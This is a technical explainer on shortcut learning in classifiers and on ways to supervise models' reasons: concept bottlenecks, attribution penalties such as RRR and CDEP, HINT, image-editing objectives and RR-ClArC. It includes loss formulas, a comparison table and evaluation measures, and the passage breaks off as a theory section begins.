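# Supervising a model's reasons to reduce shortcut learning: concept labels, region penalties and human rationales compared

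## Shortcuts and the annotations meant to prevent them

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model bases its predictions on a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a well-known case in which a pneumonia classifier picked up hospital-specific marks on chest X-rays, such as a metal token, which were informative because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. The classifier made reasonably good predictions without learning much about pneumonia, but it did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

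Ordinary supervised training gives a model inputs paired with correct answers, called labels. Explanation supervision, one remedy for shortcut learning, adds annotations of why each label is right. Annotators may name intermediate properties of an object, mark regions of an image, highlight words in a text or write out their reasons. Training then pushes the model towards predictions that fit those annotations. How much this helps depends on what information each kind of annotation contains and on how one measures success.

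### One label, two cues

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset called TravelingBirds, built by cutting birds out of their original photographs and pasting each species onto its own category of scenery. If every black-billed cuckoo in the training set appears on a forest path, for example, a model can label the cuckoos correctly by recognising either the bird or the path. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the labels, and neither rule makes any errors on the training set, so the labels provide no basis for choosing between them.

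Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the same point with simple pictures of stars and moons. The stars always appear in the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are smaller, appear in the other two corners. A network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels or by location. People expect it to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the intended rule.

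When either cue would fit the training labels, ease of learning often determines which one the model uses. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reviews several explanations for why models so often learn the unintended cue, including that it may be simpler to learn or less noisy than the intended one. Both are plausible for the cuckoo, because a path fills most of the frame, while the bird is small, turns its head and changes posture.

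An ordinary test does not reveal the problem. The training and test sets usually come from a random split of one collection of data, so the test photographs also show cuckoos on forest paths, and the path-recognising model passes. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the validation data developers use to choose between models has the same problem. To tell the two models apart, the test images have to show the bird against a different background, as in TravelingBirds, where the black-billed cuckoo appears in a coffee shop.

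A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. A *core feature* is a property of the input that is relevant to the label in all the conditions of interest. Usage varies. Geirhos and colleagues call the whole decision rule a shortcut, while *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the word only for cases in which a model relies on the misleading correlation. Applying the word to the cue keeps the presence of a shortcut in the data separate from a model's reliance on it.

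Which cue counts as the shortcut depends on the task. If the aim were to sort photographs by habitat, the path would be the core feature and the bird would be the shortcut. Some shortcuts reflect real correlations. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so a larger and more careful sample would preserve that correlation. Other shortcuts come from the way someone gathered the images, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds. In both cases, the labels alone don't prevent the model from using the cue.

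A *shifted test* is a test set in which the link between shortcut and label is broken, reversed or absent. When the shortcut is the background of a bird photo, random scenery breaks the link, scenery that belonged to a different species during training reverses it, and a plain grey backdrop removes it. These tests differ in severity, and a model that classifies birds correctly against grey may still fail when the background is one it learned to associate with another species.

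In many datasets the shortcut has exceptions, and average accuracy can hide a model's failure on them. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) constructed the Waterbirds dataset, in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds usually against land. Label and background divide the photographs into four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. On data with those proportions, a model could get every such image wrong and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and shortcut value, would be zero.

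Computing it requires a *group label*, an annotation of whether an example contains the shortcut ("forest path: yes"). Delzer and Bender call this the confounder label and use "group label" for the pair of class and confounder, but the two usages carry the same information because the class is already known. Developers can also train with group labels, for instance by improving the model on whichever group it currently does worst on, which makes them a natural alternative to explanation supervision. However, someone must already have identified the shortcut, and Delzer and Bender note that such annotations are rarely available in practice. Group labels also help little in the strict cuckoo example, where the training set contains no cuckoo away from the path.

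### What an annotator can add to the photograph

Take the cuckoo on the forest path again, with its label in place, and ask an annotator for more.

In *concept supervision*, the annotator fills in a list of named properties, such as black bill, brown back and white underparts. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes for features such as wing colour and beak shape. A model can learn to predict these attributes alongside the species. A *concept bottleneck model* computes the species only from its predicted concepts, so scenery, which is not on the list, can affect the answer only through those predictions.

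A model trained with concept labels may still use a shortcut indirectly, to predict the concepts themselves. The labels specify which properties matter, but not where in the image to find them. If every cuckoo stands on a forest path, the path is also evidence for "black bill", although a weaker cue once other black-billed species appear against other scenery. Because individual annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote and gave every bird of a species the same concept values, so the labels describe what cuckoos generally look like rather than what is visible in a particular photograph. They also do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. A concept such as "found in woodland", for example, would train the model to use the background.

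A *region mask* marks pixels as relevant or irrelevant to the label. Training with one requires an estimate of which pixels the model relies on. This estimate, called an *attribution*, scores each part of the input by its estimated influence on the output. The scores form a heatmap when displayed over a photograph. The simplest attribution is the *input gradient*, the derivative of the output with respect to each input value. It is large where a small change to a pixel would noticeably change the prediction.

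To mark *irrelevant* pixels, the annotator paints over the path and the trees and leaves the bird clear. An *attribution penalty*, a training term that penalizes attribution in the painted area, then discourages the model from using it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained networks with masks of this form in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They made the penalty soft instead of deleting the masked pixels because human masks may be imprecise, and their method does not need a mask for every image. The model remains free to use anything outside the painted area, so the mask excludes the path without indicating whether bill, tail or plumage identifies the species. If the annotator has painted over only the one object that looked suspicious, the model can still use any shortcut the annotator missed.

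For a mask of *relevant* pixels, the annotator outlines the bird, or perhaps only its head. *Attribution alignment*, a training term that rewards attribution in places marked relevant, uses this outline. If the outline encloses the whole bird and the paint covers everything else, the two masks contain the same information and differ only in how training uses them. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, observe that penalising wrong regions does not necessarily guide a model to the right reason, and that rewarding right regions does not ensure that it avoids the misleading one. A model can attend to the bird and still use the path. They also argue that the right reason is harder for a person to know than the wrong one, since the relevant part of an image is usually much smaller than the irrelevant part. For example, far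 more people can see that a path does not make a bird a cuckoo than can name the markings that identify one.

Both kinds of mask depend on the shortcut having a location in the image, which some shortcuts lack. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel include a colour cast over the entire image among the shortcuts they study. If every cuckoo photograph had a greenish tint, the tint would colour the feathers as well as the leaves, and no mask could separate it from the bird.

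A written reason has no such restriction. The annotator might write, "This is a black-billed cuckoo because its bill is entirely black and it has a red ring around its eye." *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) uses a photograph of a western grebe to show how a good reason differs from a description. A caption that mentions a large bird with a white neck and a black back, in the water, is accurate but would also fit a Laysan albatross. An explanation has to mention features that are both visible in the image and distinctive of the species, such as the grebe's red eye. The caption also mentions the water, which is the sort of cue that explanation supervision is supposed to exclude.

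In writing, the annotator can connect features to the label and rule out alternatives. But the sentence does not point to any pixels, so a model has to learn what "red ring around its eye" refers to. A model may also learn to produce good sentences while its species predictions still depend on the path. Hendricks and colleagues distinguish explanations that justify a label from explanations of how a model arrived at it, and an annotator can supply only the first kind.

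### Highlighted words

Text has shortcuts too. A model trained to decide whether one sentence contradicts another can rely on words such as "never", because the people who wrote the training sentences often produced contradictions by adding a negation. A *rationale* is a human justification of a label. For text, it is either free-form text or a set of highlighted words.

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) illustrates highlighting with a one-sentence film review labeled negative. The reviewer calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and declines to "waste any more words on it". An annotator who highlights only "extraordinarily horrendous" has supplied a *sufficient* rationale, meaning that the marked words are enough to justify the label. The rationale is not *comprehensive*, because the refusal to waste words also reveals the reviewer's opinion. A comprehensive rationale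 would include both phrases, so that no support for the label is left unhighlighted.

Wiegreffe and Marasović report that instructions to annotators typically encourage short and sufficient highlights without asking for comprehensive ones. An unmarked word may therefore be irrelevant, or it may be good evidence that the annotator did not need. A training method that treats every unmarked word as irrelevant will sometimes penalize the model for using good evidence.

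Highlights can also show only which words in the text matter, while free text can express more, as Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) note in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*. One example in *Teach Me to Explain* pairs a sentence about a race dog running on a track with one that has the dog running around his yard. An annotator can highlight "track" and "yard", but has to write down that people do not usually have race tracks in their yards, which is why the sentences conflict. Either form can be wrong. Hartmann and Sonntag caution that human explanations can be incomplete and subjective, and that a person who labels an example correctly may still explain it poorly, since explaining takes deeper knowledge than labelling.

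### Three ways to measure success

After training on such annotations, developers usually inspect the model's own explanations, which have two properties that are easy to confuse. *Plausibility* is how well an explanation agrees with a human annotation. *Fidelity*, which many authors call faithfulness, is how well an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. If a model relies on the forest path to predict "cuckoo", a heatmap that highlights the path is implausible but has high fidelity, and it is useful because it exposes the fault. A heatmap that highlights the bird would be plausible but wrong about what the model relies on.

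*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that conflating plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also notes that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process.

Three measures of success follow, and published work does not always report all of them.

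*Accuracy on a shifted test* is the most direct measure. It shows whether the model still recognises the cuckoo in the coffee shop. It covers only the shift that the testers built, and by itself it doesn't show why a model did better or worse. Even a model that ignores backgrounds can do worse, because unfamiliar scenery can make a bird harder to see.

*Accuracy on inputs that contain only the shortcut* measures how much the model relies on it. The tester removes the cuckoo, fills the gap with a neutral colour and asks the model for a species. A model that makes no use of scenery should do no better than guessing. If it answers "black-billed cuckoo" to an empty forest path, it has learned the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues also test the model on images that contain only the foreground object, which is sensible because a model that had become worse at everything would also score low on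 the empty path. However, a picture with no bird is an odd input for a bird classifier, and a cue that the model uses when nothing else is available may influence its answer less when the bird is present.

*Agreement of the explanation with the annotation* scores plausibility, for example as the share of attribution that falls inside the outline of the bird, or the overlap between the words that matter most to the model and the words that a person highlighted. It is easy to compute once the annotations exist. Attribution penalties and attribution alignment directly optimise this agreement, so an improvement may show only that training met its objective. Dembinsky and colleagues state that better agreement does not show that a model relies on the intended features, and experiments have found that the measures can disagree.

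Even perfect agreement between a model's attribution and the annotated region would not rule out a shortcut such as the greenish tint. All of the attribution could fall inside the outline of the cuckoo while the model identified the species from the tint in the feathers. The model would then label a blank green image as a cuckoo and miss the cuckoo in a photograph with normal colours.

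## How each kind of annotation enters training

A neural network computes its output using many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters to reduce a *loss*, a number that is large when the outputs are wrong. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ for a photograph whose correct species the model gives probability $p$. This is about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. At each step, training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An annotation can affect the model only by changing part of this calculation.

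Most methods add a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{exp}}$$

Here $L_{\text{label}}$ is the ordinary loss on the labels, $L_{\text{exp}}$ measures disagreement with the annotation, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the developer chooses. If $\lambda$ is too small, the annotation has no effect, and if it is too large, the model learns too little from the labels. Friedrich and colleagues chose values from 0.1 to 1,000,000, depending on the method and dataset, based on accuracy on test images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. They point out that a developer with real data may not have such images.

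### Predicting the label from concepts

A concept bottleneck model uses a function $g$ to turn an image $x$ into $k$ numbers, one for each concept, and a second function $f$ to turn those numbers into a label, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. Koh and colleagues build one from an existing network by resizing one of its layers to $k$ units and training each unit to match one concept. They compare three ways of training $g$ and $f$. In the formulas below, photograph $i$ has image $x^{(i)}$, label $y^{(i)}$ and annotated concepts $c^{(i)}$. $L_Y$ is the loss on the label, $L_{C_j}$ is the loss on concept $j$, and "arg min" means the choice that makes the sum smallest.

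The *independent* bottleneck trains the parts separately:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)});\, c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)});\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

During training, $f$ receives only the annotated concepts and nothing computed from a photograph. Every bird of a species has the same concept values in this dataset, so $f$ learns from at most 200 distinct lists, one per species. It therefore cannot learn anything about scenery, although scenery can still influence $g$. $f$ is trained on clean annotations, but at test time it uses the predictions of $g$, including the mistakes.

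The *sequential* bottleneck removes that mismatch. It trains $g$ in the same way, then trains $f$ on the concepts that $g$ predicts:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)}));\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

This lets $f$ give less weight to a concept that $g$ predicts badly. But $f$ now receives numbers computed from the photograph, and in classification these are unrounded scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Scores of 2 and 5 may both mean "black bill". If the score tends to be higher when the photograph contains a path, $f$ can use the difference.

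The *joint* bottleneck trains both parts at once:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)}));\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)});\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

Errors in predicting the species now also change $g$, so the concept scores can drift from their annotated meaning when that improves the prediction. The weight $\lambda$ limits this drift. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the concept labels stop mattering and the result is an ordinary network, while a very large $\lambda$ approximates the sequential bottleneck. Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$ for the bird photographs. This is a stronger constraint than the small value suggests, because the sum runs over 112 concepts and their combined weight is a little over 1.

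A *multitask* model uses the same annotations without a bottleneck. One network predicts both the concepts and the label, and training minimizes the sum of their losses. The label predictor receives the network's full internal representation of the image. Concept labels encourage that representation to include bills and plumage, but nothing prevents the label predictor from using the path too. Changing "black bill" to "no" can change the species prediction in a bottleneck model, but not in a multitask model, where the label does not depend on the concept outputs. Some models feed both the image and the predicted concepts to the label predictor. Editing a concept then has some effect, but the predictor can still rely on the image instead.

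### Penalising attribution in the wrong place

Ross and colleagues train on the following loss:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\big(A_{nd}\,G_{nd}\big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2, \qquad G_{nd} = \sum_k \frac{\partial \log \hat y_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

The index $n$ runs over the $N$ training images, $k$ over the $K$ classes, and $d$ over the $D$ values in each image, three per pixel in a colour photograph. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives class $k$. The annotation $A_{nd}$ is 1 where the annotator has marked the value as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The input gradient $G_{nd}$ is here the derivative of the log probabilities, summed over the classes, with respect to the input value $x_{nd}$. The $\theta_i$ are the model's parameters.

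The first term is cross-entropy, and the last is a standard penalty on large parameters. The middle term is the attribution penalty, usually called RRR after the paper's title. It sums the squared input gradients over all marked values. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda_1$ so that the first two terms are similar in size, and in most of their experiments this value was 1,000.

A model with two inputs shows why the formula uses logarithms. Let $b$ measure the evidence from the bird and $p$ the evidence from the path, and let the probability of "cuckoo" be $\hat y = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ with $s = w_b b + w_p p$. The derivative of $\hat y$ with respect to $p$ is $w_p\,\hat y(1-\hat y)$. At $\hat y = 0.99$ this is about $0.01\,w_p$, so a penalty on this derivative would be tiny for a confident model, even one that relied heavily on the path. The derivative of $\log \hat y + \log(1-\hat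 y)$ is $w_p(1-2\hat y)$, or about $-0.98\,w_p$ at the same point. (It vanishes when $\hat y = 0.5$, where the model is undecided.) The penalty remains substantial for confident predictions, and training can reduce it by moving $w_p$ toward zero. Ross and colleagues found that the logarithmic version worked best in practice.

They also considered enlarging the gradients in relevant regions rather than shrinking those in irrelevant ones, but gave two reasons against it. First, a model can depend on the bird and still have a small gradient there, because a small change to the feathers should not alter a confident answer. Second, nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant gradient is zero.

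Training with this penalty needs second derivatives, because the penalty contains a derivative with respect to the input and each training step differentiates it again with respect to the parameters. This is easy in the two-input model, where the gradient depends on a few visible numbers. In a deep network, the input gradient depends on parameters in every layer. The software works backwards through the network to compute it, then backwards through that calculation. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, put the memory requirement at more than double that of ordinary training. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, traces input-gradient penalties to "double backpropagation", a 1992 method that penalises the gradient of the loss everywhere in the input, with no annotation.

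An input gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes in a given photograph. Suppose one unit in the network responds to forest paths and is at its maximum for every cuckoo picture. Brightening or darkening a few pixels of the path has no effect on the unit, so the gradient there is close to zero, even though removing the path would change the answer. Ross reports a related problem on a simple two-dimensional task, where training with a penalty that far outweighed the cross-entropy moved the model towards settings in which the gradients were zero in odd parts of the input space.

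### Penalties on other attributions

Pixels are not the only place to apply the penalty. A convolutional network, the standard design for images before transformers, passes a photograph through layers that detect increasingly complex patterns. Its last convolutional layer holds a set of coarse grids, called activation maps, each recording where a pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM*, an attribution method from the 2016 paper *Grad-CAM*, uses these maps. If $s$ is the score of a class and $H^k_{ij}$ is the value of map $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, the method averages the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each map and then combines the maps:

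$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial H^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{heatmap} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k H^k\Big)$$

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, kept Ross's loss but replaced the gradient at the pixels with the gradient at this last layer. The version that Friedrich and colleagues tested penalises the finished heatmap instead. Both versions save time because the second derivatives run through fewer layers, but they lose resolution. Each cell summarises a wide patch of the photograph, so a cell over the cuckoo's tail may also contain information about the path beside it.

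Rieger and colleagues avoid second derivatives. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), starts from a group of pixels $S$, such as those covering the path. It then splits the network's class scores $g(x)$ into two parts:

$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)$$

$\beta$ is the contribution of the group and $\gamma$ is everything else. The algorithm computes the split layer by layer as the image passes forwards through the network. Where a layer only multiplies and adds, the two contributions can travel through it separately, apart from any constant that the layer adds. Other layers need a rule. Many networks set negative numbers to zero, for example. If the path contributes 2 and the rest of the image contributes −3, the total is −1 and the layer outputs 0, and there is no obvious way to divide that 0 between them. The penalty then compares each group's contribution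 with a target $e_{i,S}$ that the annotator supplies:

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_i \sum_S \big\| \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S} \big\|_1$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. The target for a shortcut is zero. Rieger and colleagues convert the scores to a probability-like scale before comparing them with the target.

Because $\beta$ comes from the forward pass, ordinary training can optimise it directly. It can also measure the importance of combinations of pixels. Rieger and colleagues use this to require that no pixel has any importance in isolation, so that only arrangements of pixels can affect the answer. This rules out a shortcut based on colour even when the colour covers the core feature. With birds, it would also remove useful information, since plumage colour often identifies the species. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic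 attribution priors* (2019) notes that each type of layer needs its own decomposition rule, which may make the method difficult or impossible to use with some networks, such as those based on attention.

Another variant, Right for Better Reasons (RBR), uses influence functions. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) adopted these from statistics to estimate how a model's parameters would change if one training example counted slightly more. RBR applies a similar idea to each pixel of a training image, estimating how strongly a change to that pixel would alter the trained model. As Friedrich and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies a simplified form of this influence by the input gradient, then penalises the square of the product inside the mask. The penalty is therefore largest when a marked pixel affects both the prediction and what the model learns.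 The influence already contains a second derivative, and training differentiates it once more.

Training time depends heavily on the attribution method. Friedrich and colleagues timed 50 passes through a set of small clothing images, each with a grey square planted as a shortcut. Ordinary training took 95 seconds. The penalty on Grad-CAM took 284 seconds, CDEP 445, the original penalty on input gradients 489, and the influence-function method 1,205. They also found that CDEP needed the most graphics memory, which is hard to reconcile with Rieger and colleagues' statement that it needs only a small, constant amount of memory beyond ordinary training. This may be partly because Rieger and colleagues saved memory by freezing the early layers of their skin-cancer model, which CDEP allows.

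### Rewarding attribution in the right place

Ross and colleagues objected to enlarging relevant gradients because nobody knows how large they should be. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, avoid this problem by comparing ranks. Their method, Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), is meant for models that answer questions about images, where the shortcut is often in the question. For example, a model may answer "yellow" whenever someone asks about the colour of bananas. The annotations come from an earlier experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred image until they could answer the question. The sharpened parts form a map of relevant regions.

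The network in this method receives an image as a set of rectangular regions that an object detector has proposed. For each region $r$, HINT computes a human score from the average value of the map inside the region, $E_{\text{in}}$, and outside it, $E_{\text{out}}$:

$$s_r = \frac{E_{\text{in}}(r)}{E_{\text{in}}(r)+E_{\text{out}}(r)}$$

The network's score for the same region is a sum of gradients. If $o$ is the model's score for the correct answer and $P^r_i$ are the numbers that describe region $r$, then

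$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P^r_i}$$

HINT uses the correct answer even when the model predicts another one, because it is unclear what good evidence for a wrong answer would be. Human scores lie between 0 and 1 while gradients have no fixed range, so comparing the two sizes would be meaningless. The loss looks only at pairs of regions that the network and the people rank in opposite orders. With $\mathcal S$ as the set of those pairs,

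$$L_{\text{HINT}} = \sum_{(r',\,r)\in\mathcal S} \big|\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_{r}\big| \;+\; \lambda L_{\text{label}}$$

Suppose people rank the cuckoo's head above its wing and the wing above the path, while the network's scores are 0.2 for the head, 0.5 for the wing and 0.8 for the path. All three pairs are in the wrong order, so the first term of the loss is 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.2. The term falls to zero once the order is right, so the loss can move the path to the bottom of the ranking without making the model ignore it. Scores of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, for example, would make the term zero, although the path would matter almost as much as the head.

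HINT also needs second derivatives, since its network scores are gradients. Supervising *attention*, the weights with which many networks combine image regions, would take less computation. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that this constrains the network too little. The network computes its attention weights before its final layers, and those layers can still base the answer on the wording of the question instead of the regions the attention selected.

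Other forms of attribution alignment compare the model's attribution map directly with the human one. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern, whatever their scale. The version that Friedrich and colleagues call HINT takes the squared difference between a normalised Grad-CAM heatmap and the mask. This loss differs from the original HINT loss and is stricter, because it sets a target value for every cell of the grid. Their results for "HINT" therefore apply to this variant.

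Normalising the attribution also changes how a model can lower the penalty. Under Ross and colleagues' loss, a model can lower it by shrinking its gradients everywhere. Ying and colleagues scale each attribution to a fixed length before they penalise the part outside the relevant region, so the model has to reduce the attribution outside the region relative to the attribution inside it.

### Altering the images

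All the losses on attributions depend on the attribution describing the model well. Another method uses the annotation to edit the training images and leaves the explanation out of the loss. If the edit removes the path from some of the cuckoo pictures but keeps the label, a model that relies on the path makes mistakes on those pictures, and the ordinary loss corrects it.

Schramowski and colleagues do this with *counterexamples*. The model predicts a label for an image and displays an attribution. If the label is right but the attribution is wrong, a person marks the parts that the attribution wrongly shows as relevant. For each marked part, the method adds $c$ copies of the image to the training set, with the same label but with that part replaced by random values, a chosen alternative, or the corresponding part of another training image of the same class. The method doesn't require derivatives,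 so it works with any kind of model. Friedrich and colleagues found that training with it took 179 seconds, compared with 95 for ordinary training, because the training set had doubled.

Counterexamples cover only the shortcuts that the attribution shows, because the person marks regions in response to the attribution. The replacement for a marked region can also preserve the shortcut. If every cuckoo in the training set stands on a forest path, taking the replacement from another cuckoo picture just substitutes one path for another. Random values break the link, but they produce images unlike any the model will receive in use.

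Ying and colleagues use masks of relevant regions to build two other kinds of altered input. Let $x_e$ be the image with everything outside the relevant region replaced, and $x_u$ the image with the relevant region itself replaced. The *sufficiency* objective trains the model to give the correct label from the relevant region alone:

$$L_{\text{Suff}} = \text{CrossEntropy}\big(f(x_e),\, y\big)$$

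The *uncertainty* objective trains it to have no opinion when the relevant region is missing:

$$L_{\text{Unc}} = \text{KL}\big(\text{Uniform},\, f(x_u)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. "Uniform" gives every label the same probability, so with 200 species, the model should assign 0.5% to each when it receives an image of a forest path with no bird. According to Ying and colleagues, earlier work trained the model to predict anything except the true class for such images. That objective is flawed because a model can satisfy it by learning that a forest path means "not a cuckoo", and so still relying on the path.

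The sufficiency objective teaches the model to recognise a cuckoo without scenery. But the original photographs remain in the training set, and the path still predicts the label in those, so the model may continue to use both cues when both are present. The uncertainty objective discourages the model from naming a species from the path alone, but doesn't teach it about bills. Ying and colleagues also tried an *invariance* objective, which trains the model to give the same output for two altered versions of an image that share the relevant region but keep different amounts of the rest. In tuning, a penalty on attributions outside the region worked better, so their combined method, VisFIS, adds the label loss, sufficiency, uncertainty, attribution alignment and that penalty, each with its own weight.

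Whatever replaces a hidden region can itself become a cue. Ying and colleagues worked with lists of numbers describing image regions and, after comparing several options, replaced each hidden region's numbers with −1. Dembinsky and colleagues, who adapted the objectives to pixels, filled the area around the object with the average background colour. For the uncertainty objective, they covered the object with a circle large enough to enclose it, because the outline of a cuckoo, for example, would reveal the species.

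If a greenish tint covers the whole photograph, removing the scenery leaves the tint on the bird, so sufficiency training still rewards a model that uses it. Uncertainty training removes the bird instead and discourages the model from predicting "cuckoo" from the tint that remains in the scenery. In principle, uncertainty training can therefore address a shortcut that no mask can separate from the bird.

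### A direction in place of a region

Another approach is to look for such a shortcut inside the network. At any chosen layer, the network represents an image $x$ as $m$ numbers, its activations $a(x)$, which can be treated as a point in $m$-dimensional space. If photographs with a green tint tend to lie on one side of this space and photographs without it on the other, some direction in the space corresponds to the tint. A *concept activation vector* is an estimate of that direction. The "concept" can be anything that someone can recognise in examples, including a shortcut.

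The usual way to find the vector is to train a simple classifier to separate the activations of images with the concept from those without it, then take the direction at right angles to the boundary. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety* (2024), object that the direction that best separates two groups does not necessarily point from one to the other, because the classifier also adjusts to noise in the activations. They use a formula based on correlation instead:

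$$h = \sum_{x,\,t} \big(a(x)-\bar a\big)\big(t-\bar t\,\big)$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 otherwise, and the bars mark averages over all labelled images. Multiplying out the sum shows that $h$ points from the average activation of images without the concept to the average activation of those with it.

The annotation is a group label, with one yes-or-no answer per image. The comparison works best when the tinted and untinted photographs show the same species. If all the tinted photographs show cuckoos and all the others show different birds, the difference between the averages includes the cuckoo as well as the tint, and a penalty along $h$ would also discourage the model from using the bird.

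Dreyer and colleagues' method, Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC), then applies the idea of Ross and colleagues' penalty to this direction. If $\tilde f$ is the part of the network above the chosen layer, the added term is

$$L_{\text{RR}}(x) = \big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h\big)^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_a \tilde f$ measures how the output changes with each activation, and its product with $h$ measures how the output changes when the activations move slightly in the direction of the tint. Training pushes this product towards zero. The layers up to and including the chosen one have to stay frozen, because changing them could change the tint's direction, and $h$ would then no longer describe it.

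With several classes, the method first multiplies each class's output by a number $m_i$ and adds the results. Setting $m_i$ to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest removes the shortcut for that class only, which is useful when the same property is a core feature for another class. To correct all classes, Dreyer and colleagues choose each $m_i$ at random as 1 or −1 for every image. If every $m_i$ were 1, responses from different classes could cancel. A green tint might raise the score for "cuckoo" by as much as it lowers the score for "gull", and the two responses would then sum to zero although the tint affected both scores. With random signs, the average penalty equals the sum of the squared responses, so they no longer cancel.

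Two related methods change the activations. Augmentive ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the shortcut's direction to the activations of every image during further training, so its presence is no longer informative. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) suppresses the direction when the model is in use and needs no further training. Dreyer and colleagues point out that neither method can be limited to a single class. Ross had suggested in 2018 penalising a model's sensitivity to a concept after isolating the concept with a separate network.

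Like other gradient penalties, RR-ClArC is limited to measuring the response to small changes. It also assumes that the shortcut corresponds to a single direction in the chosen layer. But it can be applied to a wider range of shortcuts. Dreyer and colleagues apply it to X-rays with increased brightness, and to skin images with a message hidden in the least significant bits of the pixel values, which a person can hardly see and could not outline.

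| Method | Annotation needed | What training constrains | Shortcuts it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck (independent, sequential or joint) | Concept values for each image or class | The route from image to label, which has to pass through the concept scores | None by name; it excludes cues that leave no trace in the concept scores |
| Multitask concept model | Concept values for each image or class | An additional set of outputs | None; the label predictor can still use any cue |
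| RRR | Mask of irrelevant pixels | Input gradients inside the mask | Cues with a location separate from the core feature |
| RRR on Grad-CAM | Mask of irrelevant areas | Gradients or heatmap at the last convolutional layer | Located cues that a coarse grid can separate from the core feature |
| CDEP | Groups of pixels with a target importance | Each group's contribution to the class scores | Located cues, and the colour of isolated pixels |
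| RBR | Mask of irrelevant pixels | Input gradient multiplied by influence on training | Cues with a location separate from the core feature |
| HINT | Map of relevant regions | The order of regions by importance | None by name; it demotes whatever lies in less relevant regions |
| Counterexamples | Parts wrongly treated as relevant, and a way to replace them | Predictions on edited copies | Any cue that someone can edit without damaging the core feature |
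| Sufficiency | Outline of the core feature | Predictions when only the core feature remains | Cues outside the outline |
| Uncertainty | Outline of the core feature | Confidence when the core feature is missing | Cues that remain after its removal, including a tint |
| RR-ClArC | One yes-or-no answer per image | Sensitivity along one direction in a layer | Any cue that the layer represents as a direction, with or without a location |

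## What theory predicts

A model with only two inputs can show what each kind of supervision achieves in principle. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature $x_c$ equals $y$ plus normally distributed noise of variance 1, and the shortcut $x_s$ equals $y$ plus separate normally distributed noise of variance 0.25. The shortcut is less noisy, just as a forest path can be easier to recognise than a small bird with its head turned.

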